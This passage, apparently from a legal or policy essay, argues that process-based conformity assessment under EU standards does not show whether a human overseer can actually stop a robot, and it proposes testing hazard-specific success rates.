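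This is the most plausible objection as an account of what the law may accept, especially if the final standard relies on process and the Official Journal cites it. It doesn't justify relying on the level of automation or the overseer's role, though, since neither is a record of a process. Process requirements also differ greatly in what they would uncover. A provider could document the overseer's role, train her and review the documents every year without discovering that she can stop the robot in only one case out of ten. If the process required the provider to set a success rate for each hazard it leaves to her, and to test whether she achieves it under normal working conditions, the assessor would have a result to check as well as the paperwork.
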